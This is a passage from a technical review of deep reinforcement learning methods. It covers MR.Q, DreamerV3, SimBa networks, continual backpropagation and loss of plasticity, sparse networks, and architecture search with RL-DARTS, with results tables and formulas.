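MR.Q ran on 118 environments, with ten seeds each and a single set of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). The environments were five Gym tasks, 28 robot-control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite with joint positions and velocities as input, the same 28 with camera images, and 57 Atari games. Training took between 500,000 and 2.5 million steps. MR.Q had the best average on both versions of the Control Suite and came slightly behind a specialised method, TD7, on Gym. On Atari it scored higher than three standard methods that do not learn a model, but lower than DreamerV3, whose network is 40 times as large.

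The most relevant comparison trains the same encoder through the value error alone, without the predictive loss. Scores fell by 0.56 on Gym and by 0.78 on Atari, where 1 is human performance. On the Control Suite, which is scored from 0 to 1, the drop was smaller, at 0.19 from joint readings and 0.07 from images.

MR.Q is general-purpose only within limits. It uses a different encoder for images than for lists of numbers, so its designers still supply some knowledge about the input. Fujimoto and colleagues also say that it is not equipped for tasks that need difficult exploration or memory of earlier observations. Training with a predictive loss can only capture structure that is present in the experience the agent has collected.

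### World models

An agent that can predict the consequences of its actions can also practise on its own predictions. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes DreamerV3, which does this with three networks that train at the same time: a *world model*, a *critic* that estimates values, and an *actor* that chooses actions.

At each step, the world model's encoder compresses the image or sensor reading into a code z, using a running memory h of what has happened so far. A predictor tries to guess z from the memory alone, before it has the new observation. From h and z together, other parts predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and a decoder reconstructs the original input. The loss has three components:

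- The *prediction loss* covers the reconstruction, the reward and the continuation.
- The *dynamics loss* moves the predictor's guess toward the encoder's code.
- The *representation loss* moves the code toward the guess, which makes the codes easier to predict. It has a tenth of the weight of the others, so that the encoder does not become predictable by throwing information away.

The actor and critic then learn from imagined sequences. The world model starts from a real stored state and generates 16 steps of codes and rewards in response to the actor's choices, which requires computation but no interaction with the environment. MR.Q does not use imagined sequences. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extends MR.Q to many tasks at once, likewise uses prediction only to shape the features, without imagined sequences or planning.

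DreamerV3 uses one configuration for all tasks, so it also has to handle rewards of very different sizes. It compresses large numbers with the function sign(x) ln(|x| + 1), which turns 1 into about 0.7 and 1,000 into about 6.9. Without something like this, a learning rate that suits one game could be far too high for another.

An earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), reports results for each domain, all obtained with the same hyperparameters and one graphics processor per agent.

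| Domain | Tasks | Experience per task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 57 | 200 million frames | Beat MuZero, a planning agent that uses far more computation |
| ProcGen (games with random levels) | 16 | 50 million frames | Matched the best specialised method |
| DMLab (3D mazes and puzzles) | 30 | 100 million frames | Beat agents trained on a billion steps |
| Atari-100k | 26 | 400,000 frames | Behind EfficientZero, ahead of the rest |
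| Robot control from joint readings | 18 | 500,000 steps | Best result |
| Robot control from images | 20 | 1 million steps | Best result |
| BSuite (small diagnostic tests) | 23 | Varies | Best result |
| Minecraft diamonds | 1 | 100 million steps | First agent to succeed without human data |

The tenfold reduction in data on DMLab is less impressive than it looks, because the older agents were not designed to use data efficiently.

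Minecraft is the hardest test of sparse reward in the list. To get a diamond, a player must obtain a sequence of 12 items in a randomly generated world, and DreamerV3 received a reward only when it obtained a new item in the sequence. Every agent that Hafner and colleagues trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, which took nine days on one processor. An earlier system, VPT, had used 720 processors for nine days and learned from recordings of human players. The DreamerV3 experiment modified the rule for breaking blocks so that the agent didn't have to hold down a key for a long time. The 100 million steps equal about 58 days of play at the game's normal speed. Expert players find a diamond in 20 to 30 minutes, according to Scientific American (2025), though that leaves out the time they spent learning the game.

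The best evidence that the world model supplies the useful features comes from a test on 14 tasks, in which Hafner and colleagues blocked either the reward and value errors or the reconstruction error from shaping the representation. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction error, which does not involve reward. Most earlier agents had relied on reward and value errors instead.

A configuration that works on 150 tasks can still fail on others. In tests by Fujimoto and colleagues, DreamerV3 did not learn the Control Suite's dog and humanoid tasks at all, and on Gym it did worse than TD3, a much simpler method from 2018.

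*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces the successor, Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds purely from recorded data. During training, the agent practised only inside its world model, never in the real game. However, people had to design a new architecture for the world model.

### Why larger networks used to do worse

A network needs enough capacity to learn unknown structure. Adding weights usually helps in vision and language, but in reinforcement learning it often made agents worse. Most reinforcement learning networks for tasks without images stayed at two to five layers.

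In *SimBa*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular off-policy method for robot control, to train agents on three humanoid tasks. Performance fell as they widened SAC's ordinary dense networks from 0.1 million to 17 million weights.

One cause is that the data change as the policy improves. An agent's first experience comes from a poor policy, and a large network can fit that experience very closely. The network may then adapt slowly to later data, a problem known as *loss of plasticity*. Extra updates on each batch of experience tend to make this problem worse.

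A second cause is that weights and features tend to grow during training. An update of a given size changes a large weight proportionally less than a small one, so layers end up learning at different effective rates. In *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that even in the improved SimBa network, the effective learning rate of the early layers rose during training while that of the output layers fell.

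#### The SimBa block

SimBa replaces the dense network with a design that has three main parts:

ō = (o − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

x ← x + MLP(LayerNorm(x)), repeated for each block

z = LayerNorm(x)

The first line is *input normalization*. It subtracts the running average μ from each number in the observation o and divides by that number's running standard deviation (ε only prevents division by zero). This puts a joint angle near 0.1 and a speed near 30 on the same scale. SimBa stores raw observations and normalizes them when it uses them. Normalizing before storage could put the same observation in the replay buffer with different values at different times, and it worked less well in the tests.

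A linear layer then turns ō into the features x. In each block, x passes unchanged along the *residual path*, and a small two-layer network, the MLP, adds a correction. If the corrections are small, the whole network stays close to a linear function and becomes more complicated only where training makes it so.

*Layer normalization* rescales the features of each input to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Inside the block, this prevents the correction from depending on how large x has grown. At the end, it keeps the inputs to the output layer at a steady size.

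On the seven dog and humanoid tasks, where the maximum return is 1,000, adding the residual path to a large dense network raised SAC's average return by about 50 points, and adding layer normalization raised it by about 150. All the components together raised it by 550. Lee and colleagues attribute the gains to a bias toward simple functions. They gave networks random weights, fed them a grid of inputs and measured how rapidly the outputs varied. The architectures with the smoothest outputs before training also gained the most from extra width. They compared only a handful of architectures, though, so smoothness may be one of several relevant differences.

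Replacing the dense networks with SimBa also helped other methods on these tasks. It added 480 points to the score of DDPG, a predecessor of TD3, and 170 to that of TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model. Across 51 tasks, SAC with SimBa matched or beat most of the leading methods while using less computing time.

These results partly support advocates of architecture search, since changing the architecture alone made a very large difference. But people found the design by trial and error, and the same block then worked on all 51 tasks. Its inductive bias is toward smooth functions in general, and does not encode locality, symmetry or any other structure of a particular task.

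#### SimbaV2

SimbaV2 controls growth more strictly. It made five main changes:

- It scales every feature vector to length 1 instead of using layer normalization.
- It rescales the weights to length 1 after every update, so that they cannot grow.
- It replaces the residual sum with a weighted average of the old and new features, and learns the weights of that average.
- Its critic predicts a probability distribution over returns instead of a single number.
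- It scales rewards by the typical size of recent returns.

The table gives average scores after a million steps. A score of 1 matches TD3 on Gym and is roughly full marks or success elsewhere.

| Agent | Gym locomotion (5 tasks) | Dog and humanoid (7) | HumanoidBench (14) | All 57 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
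| TD-MPC2 | 1.04 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| MR.Q | 1.45 | 0.72 | not tested | not tested |
| SAC with SimBa | 1.15 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| SAC with SimbaV2 | 1.62 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

On the dog and humanoid tasks, MR.Q, SimBa and SimbaV2 are too close to rank. SimbaV2 outperforms SimBa most clearly on Gym and HumanoidBench. On five hard HumanoidBench tasks, SimBa stopped improving as its critic grew from 0.3 million to 17.8 million weights, while SimbaV2 kept improving.

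Some of this comes from the training recipe rather than the architecture, because the last two changes on the list are changes to training. Lee and colleagues found that the overall score fell from 0.89 to 0.85 when they removed the reward scaling, and by the same amount when the critic went back to predicting a single number. Removing only the length scaling from the input lowered it more, to 0.81.

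#### Predictive losses on a stable network

MR.Q improved the training signal, and SimBa improved the network. *Beyond Isolation* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches on 18 difficult control tasks, with eight seeds each. A predictive loss like MR.Q's made plain SAC perform worse, especially at locomotion. With a SimBa network, the same loss produced a large gain, and the combination did better than either the loss or the network alone.

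They got a further 25% on locomotion and 12% on manipulation by giving the actor and critic the raw state and action alongside the learned features, whereas MR.Q gives them only the learned features. The improvement suggests that the learned features lose some useful information, or change too much during training to be the only input. Prioritised replay, a standard technique that reuses the more informative steps more often, reduced performance when they added it from the start. Results for a single component are therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a complete agent.

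### Contrastive learning and very deep networks

Wang and colleagues used much deeper networks and an objective that needs no reward. Their agents learn to reach goals, such as a particular place in a maze. An attempt that misses its goal still shows how to reach the states it passed through, so every attempt provides usable examples.

A *contrastive loss* turns these examples into a matching exercise. The agent takes a state s and action a from its stored experience, together with a state g that it reached later in the same attempt. It mixes g with states from other attempts and has to pick out the right one. One network, φ, maps the state and action to a vector, and another, ψ, maps each candidate goal to a vector. The score of a candidate is higher the closer the two vectors are:

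f(s, a, g) = −‖φ(s, a) − ψ(g)‖

(The paper's own formula omits the minus sign, without which training would push matching pairs apart.) The loss for one example is

L = −log [ exp f(s, a, g) / Σ exp f(s, a, gⱼ) ]

where the sum runs over all the candidates. The fraction is the probability that the networks give to the right answer, so the loss is small when the true later state is much closer than the others. With 256 candidates, a correct answer carries up to eight bits of information, on a step that might have had no reward at all. The actor then learns to choose actions that score highly for the goal it has been given.

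With this loss, Wang and colleagues increased network depth from the usual 4 layers to 64, and in a few experiments to 1,024. They used residual paths and layer normalization, much as SimBa does. The score was the number of steps out of 1,000 that the agent spent near its goal. Deeper networks scored 2 to 5 times as high as 4-layer networks on robot-arm tasks, over 20 times as high in long mazes and over 50 times as high on some humanoid tasks. Since the maximum score is 1,000, the 4-layer networks must have scored below 20 on those humanoid tasks.

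The gains from added depth often came in jumps. With a 4-layer network, the humanoid fell or threw itself toward the goal, but with 16 layers it walked. In a maze with a wall in the way, a humanoid with a 256-layer network learned to vault over the wall.

One maze experiment shows a network learning structure that nobody had built into it. The agent had to start by moving away from the goal to get around a wall. The 4-layer critic gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, as if the wall were not there, while the 64-layer critic's values followed the corridor. In a related test, agents practised only on goals at most 3 units away and then had to reach goals up to about 6 units away. The 4-layer network reached only the easiest of these, while the 64-layer one sometimes reached the farthest.

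A deeper network might do better because it learns more from the same data or because it explores better and so collects better data. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues had one agent collect all the experience and trained a deep and a shallow network on it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collecting agent used a deep network, but both did badly when it used a shallow one. Depth therefore helped in both ways, but a large network could not make up for experience missing from the collected data.

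The benefit of depth depends heavily on the loss. SAC and TD3, which learn from value errors, performed no better or got worse with more than four layers. The contrastive method also gained little from depth when it learned from a fixed data set. SimBa's critic benefited more from width than from depth, so there is no general rule yet about whether to make a network deeper or wider.

### Searching over losses instead of architectures

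People designed the auxiliary losses, just as they once designed visual features and architectures, so the approach may only have shifted the manual work to the losses. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made this criticism in *Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* and responded by automating the design of the loss.

The search kept the architecture fixed and varied the loss in an outer loop. Each candidate loss takes a short sequence of states, actions and rewards and trains the encoder so that some of these predict others. Several well-known hand-designed losses fit this pattern. The full space contained about 7.5 × 10²⁰ candidate losses.

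The search was evolutionary. It trained agents with 100 different losses, kept the best quarter, and made new candidates by adding or removing elements, combining two losses, or changing the length of the sequence. It ran on three control tasks with camera images and used 16,000 GPU-hours on each. The winning loss was

L = ‖h(g(s₁), a₁, a₂, a₃) − (r₀, r₁, g′(s₂), g′(s₃))‖²

Here g is the encoder, g′ is a slowly updated copy of it, and h is a small network that predicts the next two states and two rewards from one state and three actions. Much of this resembles MR.Q's loss, but few designers would have thought to include r₀, the reward from before state s₁.

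The loss also worked on tasks that were not used in the search. After 100,000 steps on three new image tasks, agents using it scored 872, 815 and 862 out of 1,000, compared with 767, 582 and 769 for CURL, a hand-designed contrastive method. On the 26 games of Atari-100k, agents using the loss averaged 57% of human performance, compared with 38% for CURL. The search took about 50 million environment steps for each generation of 100 candidates, including those it rejected, but later tasks could use the resulting loss without a new search.

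He and colleagues then compared all the losses the search had tried. Those that included predicting the next state from the current state and action did better on average in five of six tasks, although the difference was statistically significant in only three. Predicting more states from fewer also tended to help. Predicting the reward from the current state and action was associated with lower scores in five of the six tasks. But MR.Q and DreamerV3 both use reward prediction successfully, so how useful a loss term is evidently depends on the rest of the agent.

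The search only partly answers the objection, because people defined the space, restricted it to squared error after preliminary tests, and started the search with patterns they already knew to be useful. But they built the space only from states, actions and rewards, which every reinforcement learning problem has, so this manual work requires much less knowledge of the particular task than designing an architecture around its symmetries.

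No single loss was best for every task, either. The winning loss beat the baselines on 12 of 18 tasks that used joint readings instead of images. A new search on three of those tasks took another 5,000 GPU-hours and found a loss that beat the baselines on 16 of the 18. Reconstructing the encoded state had helped with images but lowered scores on all three of those joint-reading tasks, perhaps because only the image agents trained on randomly cropped inputs, which made the reconstruction harder and more informative.

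## The case for networks that change their own structure while learning

A third approach to unknown structure searches within a single learner instead of in an outer loop. The network trains by gradient descent as usual, while a second process keeps replacing the *units* or connections that contribute least. (A unit is one element of a layer, and it outputs a simple function of the weighted sum of its inputs.) The learner has one stream of experience and never stops to compare complete designs.

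### Generate-and-test

Mahmood and Sutton (2013), in *Representation Search through Generate and Test*, applied this idea to the features of a neural network. Their method searched for better features in networks with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between input and output. Elsayed (2022), in *Investigating Generate and Test for Online Representation Search with Softmax Outputs*, describes the general procedure as continually replacing the least useful features with newly generated ones:

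1. Generate a set of features with random input weights.
2. Let the rest of the network learn how much to rely on each feature.
3. Score each feature by its usefulness.
4. Replace the worst ones with new random features, and continue.

On the 8 by 8 board, a new feature might respond to enemy stones on three arbitrary squares. Most such features are worthless, and the network soon gives them little weight. Occasionally one helps to predict who will win, and it stays.

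This kind of search is much more efficient than training every candidate separately, because a layer with 1,000 units tests 1,000 features on the same environment steps. Each feature also gets its own score, whereas Zoph and Le's controller received one reward for a whole string of choices.

The weakness is that a score measures a feature only in combination with the features the network already has. Two features that are useful only together may each get a low score, and the search may discard them one at a time. *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) applies a related method to individual weights and acknowledges a similar limitation, that its measure of a weight's usefulness assumes all the other weights stay the same.

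Generate-and-test can find auxiliary tasks as well as features. In *Auxiliary task discovery through generate-and-test*, Rafiee, Ghiassian and colleagues (2022) use it to let a reinforcement learning agent search for its own extra objectives, which people or an outer loop would otherwise supply.

### Continual backpropagation

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) extended generate-and-test to networks with many layers. Its method, *continual backpropagation*, adds one step to backpropagation, the standard way to calculate the gradient for every weight in a deep network. The added step gives a few little-used units new random weights.

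The algorithm ranks units by a running average called the *contribution utility*:

u ← βu + (1 − β) · |h| · Σ |wₖ|

Here h is the unit's current output, the wₖ are the weights on its connections to the next layer, and β is a decay rate. Dohare and colleagues set β to 0.99, so u mostly reflects the last hundred or so updates. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1, whose absolute values sum to 0.4, contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights whose absolute values sum to 0.01 contributes 0.02. The second unit is more active but has little effect on the next layer, so it is the one to replace.

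Replacement works as follows in each layer:

1. After every update, count the *eligible* units, those older than a set number of updates.
2. Multiply that number by the replacement rate ρ and add the result to a counter.
3. When the counter passes 1, replace the eligible unit with the lowest utility and subtract 1 from the counter.
4. Give the new unit random incoming weights, and set its outgoing weights, age and utility to zero.

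With 1,000 eligible units and ρ = 0.0001, the counter grows by 0.1 per step, so the layer replaces one unit about every ten steps. Most of the paper's experiments replaced units less often. In a test on photographs, the last layer had 512 units and ρ was 0.00001, which gives about one replacement every 200 updates.

The outgoing weights start at zero so that the new unit does not disturb what the network already computes. But this also gives the unit a utility of zero, so without the age limit the algorithm would immediately replace it again. For simulated robots, Dohare and colleagues used ρ = 0.0001 and an age limit of 10,000 updates. At those settings, the age limit would protect about half of the units in a layer at any time once replacement reached a steady pace.

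The utility formula is a rule of thumb, as Dohare and colleagues acknowledge, and it does not suit tanh units, whose output stays between −1 and 1. Near either limit, |h| is large but the unit can hardly learn any more. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) therefore replaces |h| with 1 − h², which favours units that can still change.

### Networks that stop learning

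The main purpose of the *Nature* paper was to show how badly ordinary networks need something like this. Its first test, Continual ImageNet, was a long series of small, about equally hard tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. A standard convolutional network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly in the early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it did no better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

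In a second test, an 18-layer network learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time. Earlier learning helped at first but began to hurt after 40 classes, and with all 100 classes the network was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on the same photographs. Continual backpropagation eliminated this loss, and in Continual ImageNet it did better than any other method tested. On the 5,000th task, a network trained with continual backpropagation needed about ten passes through the data to reach its best accuracy, while a network with fresh random weights needed about 125. So the units that survived carried over something useful from earlier tasks.

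Dohare and colleagues used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, plain PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. PPO with continual backpropagation kept improving for all 50 million steps. Experiments of this type usually stop at 3 million steps, which may be why the collapse had attracted little attention.

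Dohare and colleagues found three changes inside networks that had lost the ability to learn. The weights had grown, many units had come to duplicate one another, and many others had died. The most common type of unit outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. It dies when this happens for every input, because its gradient is then also zero and training can no longer change it. In one series of 800 tasks, up to a quarter of the units died. These changes do not fully explain the loss of learning ability, since a standard technique called dropout increased that loss without worsening any of the three.

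*L2 regularization*, a long-established penalty on large weights, preserved learning in Continual ImageNet without replacing any units. In the ant tests it prevented the collapse but kept the weights so small that the ant did not settle on the best way of walking. Continual backpropagation achieved its good reinforcement learning results with a small L2 penalty added, and without the penalty its performance depended heavily on the settings. PPO's collapse was partly due to the default settings of its optimiser, Adam, and changing them made the collapse less severe.

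### Later tests of unit replacement

McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, repeated the ant experiment in a different simulator for 400 million steps, changing the friction every 20 million. They blame continual backpropagation's remaining instability on its all-or-nothing replacements, which change the weights suddenly and by large amounts. Their own method moves each unit's incoming weights a small fraction of the way toward fresh random values and shrinks its outgoing weights by the same fraction. In the ant tests, it did this once every 1,000 updates, using a fraction of at most 1.5% and less for more useful units. The scores below are averages over the middle half of 15 seeds.

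| Method | Ant, highest return | Ant, final return | Humanoid, final return | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam alone | 8,034 | −1,921 | 1,737 | – |
| Continual backpropagation | 7,495 | 5,643 | 2,487 | 15% |
| Calibrated partial resets | 8,380 | 7,494 | 4,611 | 6% |

Continual backpropagation prevented most of the collapse, but its score still fell about a quarter from its peak. The network that chose the ant's actions had only 32 units per layer, so replacing one unit changed 3% of a layer. This may have made full replacement look worse than it would in a larger network. McCutcheon and colleagues also found that collecting more experience before each update delayed plain Adam's collapse. On ten robot-arm tasks trained separately for 2 million steps each, all the methods did about equally well because the runs were too short for the networks to lose much of their ability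 to learn.

Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2025) also found limits to replacing whole units. In *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks*, they compared it with replacing single weights. The two methods worked equally well in networks that were large enough and had no layer normalization, but replacing weights worked better in small networks and in networks with layer normalization. Although these tests used image classification, the result for layer normalization matters for reinforcement learning because SimBa and many other recent agents use it.

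*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) also questions how often loss of plasticity arises. It reports that continual backpropagation generally failed to beat plain TD3 on simulated robots in continually changing environments, and suggests that forgetting was the bigger difficulty there. Continual backpropagation doesn't address forgetting, because it measures a unit's usefulness only on current data. TD3 also learns from a replay buffer, and Dohare and colleagues expect loss of plasticity to matter most for agents with a small buffer or none.

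Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, argue that standard tests exaggerate the loss of plasticity because one task abruptly replaces another. When they blended each task gradually into the next, networks kept much more of their ability to learn. However, their tasks were supervised, and the ant that collapsed at constant friction shows that an agent can fail without an abrupt change in its environment.

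Farias and Jozefiak (2025), in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, use an analysis of a single unit to argue that resets are necessary. This argument is hard to extend to whole networks, because an L2 penalty alone was enough to maintain plasticity in Continual ImageNet.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns whether a network can keep learning for a long time. Much less of it concerns whether replacing units helps a network find the structure of one unfamiliar problem faster than ordinary training does.

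### Sparse networks and mixtures of experts

A *sparse* network lacks most of the connections of a dense one. In *dynamic sparse training*, the network removes connections that score poorly and grows new ones elsewhere while it learns. Dohare and colleagues note that this closely resembles continual backpropagation, except that it replaces connections instead of units and so also needs a rule for where to put the new ones. They report that such networks perform nearly as well as dense ones in both supervised and reinforcement learning, even with very few connections.

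Networks that improve by changing their own structure have not necessarily discovered which connections a task needs. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) obtained large gains from connections chosen at random. They removed a fixed share of the connections in SimBa networks before training and never changed the pattern afterwards. They tested two learning methods, SAC and DDPG, on the four hardest dog and humanoid tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite.

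Dense SimBa networks got worse when they grew beyond about 17 million weights. At 109 million weights, performance improved as Ma and colleagues removed more connections, up to 90%, the most they tried. The sparse networks scored up to 40% higher than dense ones of the same size and had fewer inactive units. Resetting weights during training greatly helped the large dense networks but not the sparse ones, so a random pattern of connections fixed before training had apparently solved the problem that resets address. At the default size of 4.5 million weights, removing a few connections helped slightly, but removing many hurt performance.

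A random process chooses connections without information about the task. On the 8 by 8 board, the locally connected layer uses about 12% of the possible connections. If a random process keeps 12% of the connections, a given output has about a one in 220 million chance of keeping all nine connections to its 3 by 3 neighbourhood. The SimBa networks' improvement therefore did not come from a match between their connections and the structure of walking.

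Random patterns are therefore the right baseline for dynamic methods, much as random search is for architecture search. Ma and colleagues made one such comparison, using agents that learn from each step once and never store it. They compared a fixed random pattern with SparseInit, an existing method that starts with most weights at zero but lets training change them, so missing connections can appear. Both clearly improved sample efficiency over dense networks.

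A *mixture of experts* divides part of a network into several parallel subnetworks, the experts, with a *router* that determines how much each expert contributes for a given input. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents that learn values made better use of additional weights when they had a "soft" mixture, which blends the experts instead of choosing between them. Experts might specialise in separate parts of a problem, but better scores with more weights do not show that they did. The methods differ in how far the structure can adapt:

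| Method | What changes during training | Does the structure adapt to the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Random pruning before training | Only the values of the remaining weights | No, it is random and fixed |
| Gradual pruning | A dense network loses its smallest weights | Yes, but only by removal |
| Dynamic sparse training | Connections disappear and new ones grow | Yes |
| Neuroplastic Expansion | A sparse network grows toward a dense one | Yes, while it grows |
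| Soft mixture of experts | The weights of the experts and the router | Partly: the layout is fixed, but the router learns how to use it |
| Continual backpropagation | New random units replace little-used ones | Yes, within layers of fixed size |

Population methods, which swap whole architectures during training, can change more than any of these, but they need several agents at once.

### The Alberta Plan and OaK

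The fullest statement of this view is the Alberta Plan, a research programme that Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski published in 2022. It describes an agent that learns from ordinary experience throughout its life, with no separate training phase and no data sets prepared by people. The first of its twelve steps is continual learning with supplied features, and in the second the learner finds its own features. Later steps add prediction, control and planning, and the eleventh is an architecture called OaK, short for "options and knowledge".

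Sutton presented a fuller version of OaK in a 2025 lecture. An *option* is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as "walk to the door". OaK would build its own options in a repeating cycle:

1. Construct new features from existing ones.
2. For a promising feature, set the subtask of bringing it about without giving up too much ordinary reward.
3. Learn an option that achieves the subtask.
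4. Learn a model that predicts where the option leads and how much reward it collects on the way.
5. Plan with these models, and use the results to judge which features were worth having.

In the board game, a feature might detect a surrounded enemy stone. The subtask would be to surround one, and the option would be a way of playing that achieves this. The agent could then plan in terms of captures instead of single moves. Each weight would also have its own learning rate, which the agent would adjust from experience.

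OaK goes well beyond continual backpropagation, where new units are random and a unit's score depends on its current effect on the next layer. Its features would have to be useful for planning, and new features would build on earlier successful ones.

Only parts of this cycle exist. Continual backpropagation and related methods can replace features, and the method of Rafiee and colleagues generates and tests auxiliary tasks. Sutton and several co-workers have tested the steps from subtask to planning in small simulated worlds. The complete cycle, in one agent with a deep network that creates its own features, was still a proposal when Sutton presented it. It depends on deep networks that can learn indefinitely without collapsing or forgetting, and the results so far are not good enough to assume that they can.

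### Could such a learner invent convolution?

The main objection is that these methods adjust units and connections, while the most valuable known architectures rest on larger ideas, such as the convolution's local connections and shared weights. A learner that removes useless connections could plausibly discover the local connections, and *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* offers some evidence for this. Its training method pushed unneeded weights in a dense image network to zero, and the remaining connections were mostly local. The network reached about 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, far above the dense network of d'Ascoli and colleagues, although the networks and their training also differed in other ways.

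Weight sharing is harder to learn this way. Continual backpropagation draws each new unit's weights independently, and dynamic sparse training adds and removes individual connections. Neither has an operation that makes two weights equal and keeps them equal, so the network would still have to learn the same pattern separately for every square.

The published tests of continual backpropagation do not show whether it can discover a problem's structure on its own. The networks for Continual ImageNet and CIFAR-100 already had convolution built in. Dohare and colleagues left convolution out of a test on handwritten digits, but they scrambled the pixels, which destroyed the local structure that convolution uses. The network that controlled a simulated four-legged ant had two ordinary dense layers, and nobody reported whether its units came to treat the legs alike.

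A generator might do better if it copied successful units to other positions on the board instead of drawing random ones. It would then quickly reach something like a convolution. However, its designer would have to specify what counts as the same pattern in another position, which requires knowledge that is missing when the problem's structure is unknown.

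## What architecture search has found for reinforcement-learning agents

An outer loop can include whole operations such as convolution as ready-made options, which a learner that replaces single units or connections cannot do. But most architecture search methods were built for fixed datasets of photographs or text, and they have rarely been applied to reinforcement learning. Miao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Architecture Search for Reinforcement Learning*, note that most earlier attempts evolved small networks because the evolutionary methods they used can rarely train more than about 10,000 weights. Acharya Adde and Gottschalk (2026), in *Hyperparameter and Neural Architecture Search via Evolutionary Optimization for Reinforcement Learning*, still describe the use of architecture search for agents as limited.

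### Why a falling loss can mislead a search

DARTS, the gradient-based search of Liu and colleagues, adjusts an architecture to reduce a loss. This makes sense for image classification, where a lower loss usually means more images are labeled correctly. Miao and colleagues give two reasons why it might not work for a reinforcement-learning agent.

A reinforcement-learning agent's own behaviour produces its data. In a maze whose only reward is 1 point at the exit, an agent that never gets there receives only zero rewards. A network that outputs Q = 0 for every state and action then makes no errors on this data, because the term in brackets in the Q-learning rule, r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), is 0 + 0 − 0. The loss is as low as it can be, but the agent still cannot find the exit. In a search guided by the loss, no other architecture would score better.

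A supernet can make this worse because it chooses the actions during the search. A bad mixture of operations leads to bad experience, which shapes the next mixture.

The other reason is that the loss includes terms that matter only during training. PPO's loss has three parts: one makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, one trains the value function, and one encourages the policy to keep its actions varied. All three contribute to the gradient that selects the architecture, but the finished agent's return depends only on the actions it takes.

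Some shortcuts from image classification also fail in reinforcement learning. One family of methods scores networks without training them, based on how differently each network responds to different inputs. Miao and colleagues tried such a score on data from an agent that had already learned its task, and it gave no useful guidance.

Evolutionary methods avoid the mismatch between loss and return because they can rank candidates by return. But the return of a briefly trained agent is noisy, and each measurement uses environment steps.

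### RL-DARTS

Miao and colleagues tested whether DARTS works for agents despite these problems. Their version, RL-DARTS, uses a supernet as the part of the agent that processes images, and trains the agent with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. After 25 million steps, it extracts a cell and trains a wider network from scratch, as DARTS does.

RL-DARTS adjusts the architecture values α and the weights together on the same data. When Liu and colleagues tried this shortcut on photographs, it produced an architecture worse than one chosen at random. Miao and colleagues argue that the shortcut suits reinforcement learning, where researchers usually compare agents by how well they learn the training task itself.

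The main test used the 16 Procgen games, whose levels are random. The hand-designed rival was IMPALA-CNN, a convolutional network with residual paths from 2018. Random search had about as much computing time as RL-DARTS, which was enough to try three cells per game. The scores are on a scale where a good agent gets about 1, and the Rainbow row averages the published scores for the individual games. (Rainbow is an extended version of deep Q-learning.)

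| Learning algorithm | Hand-designed network | Searched cells | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.708 | 0.709 | 0.489 |
| Rainbow | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The search found architectures about as good as the experts' design, but not clearly better. With PPO, the searched cells did better on nine games, worse on five and equally well on two. Some differences were large. The searched cell scored 0.90 on Climber, against 0.69 for the experts' design, but 0.53 on Coinrun, against 0.91. Each result comes from only three seeds, so it is hard to tell how much of this pattern would hold with more.

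The paper's headline figure is much higher, with RL-DARTS reaching up to 250% of the hand-designed network's performance. This is the best result among selected games in a different experiment, in which Miao and colleagues trained one Rainbow supernet on all 16 games at once to find a single cell for all of them. Ratios also become large easily when the baseline is close to zero, and in the single-game tests with Rainbow, the hand-designed network scored below 0.1 on six of the 16 games. The averages in the table are a better guide to what the search adds in general.

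#### One hundred random cells

To test random search more thoroughly, Miao and colleagues trained 100 random cells on two of the games, Dodgeball and Maze. All 100 did worse than both IMPALA-CNN and the cell DARTS found. Because training the Rainbow supernet took about as long as training three cells, they conclude that DARTS is about 30 times as efficient as random search.

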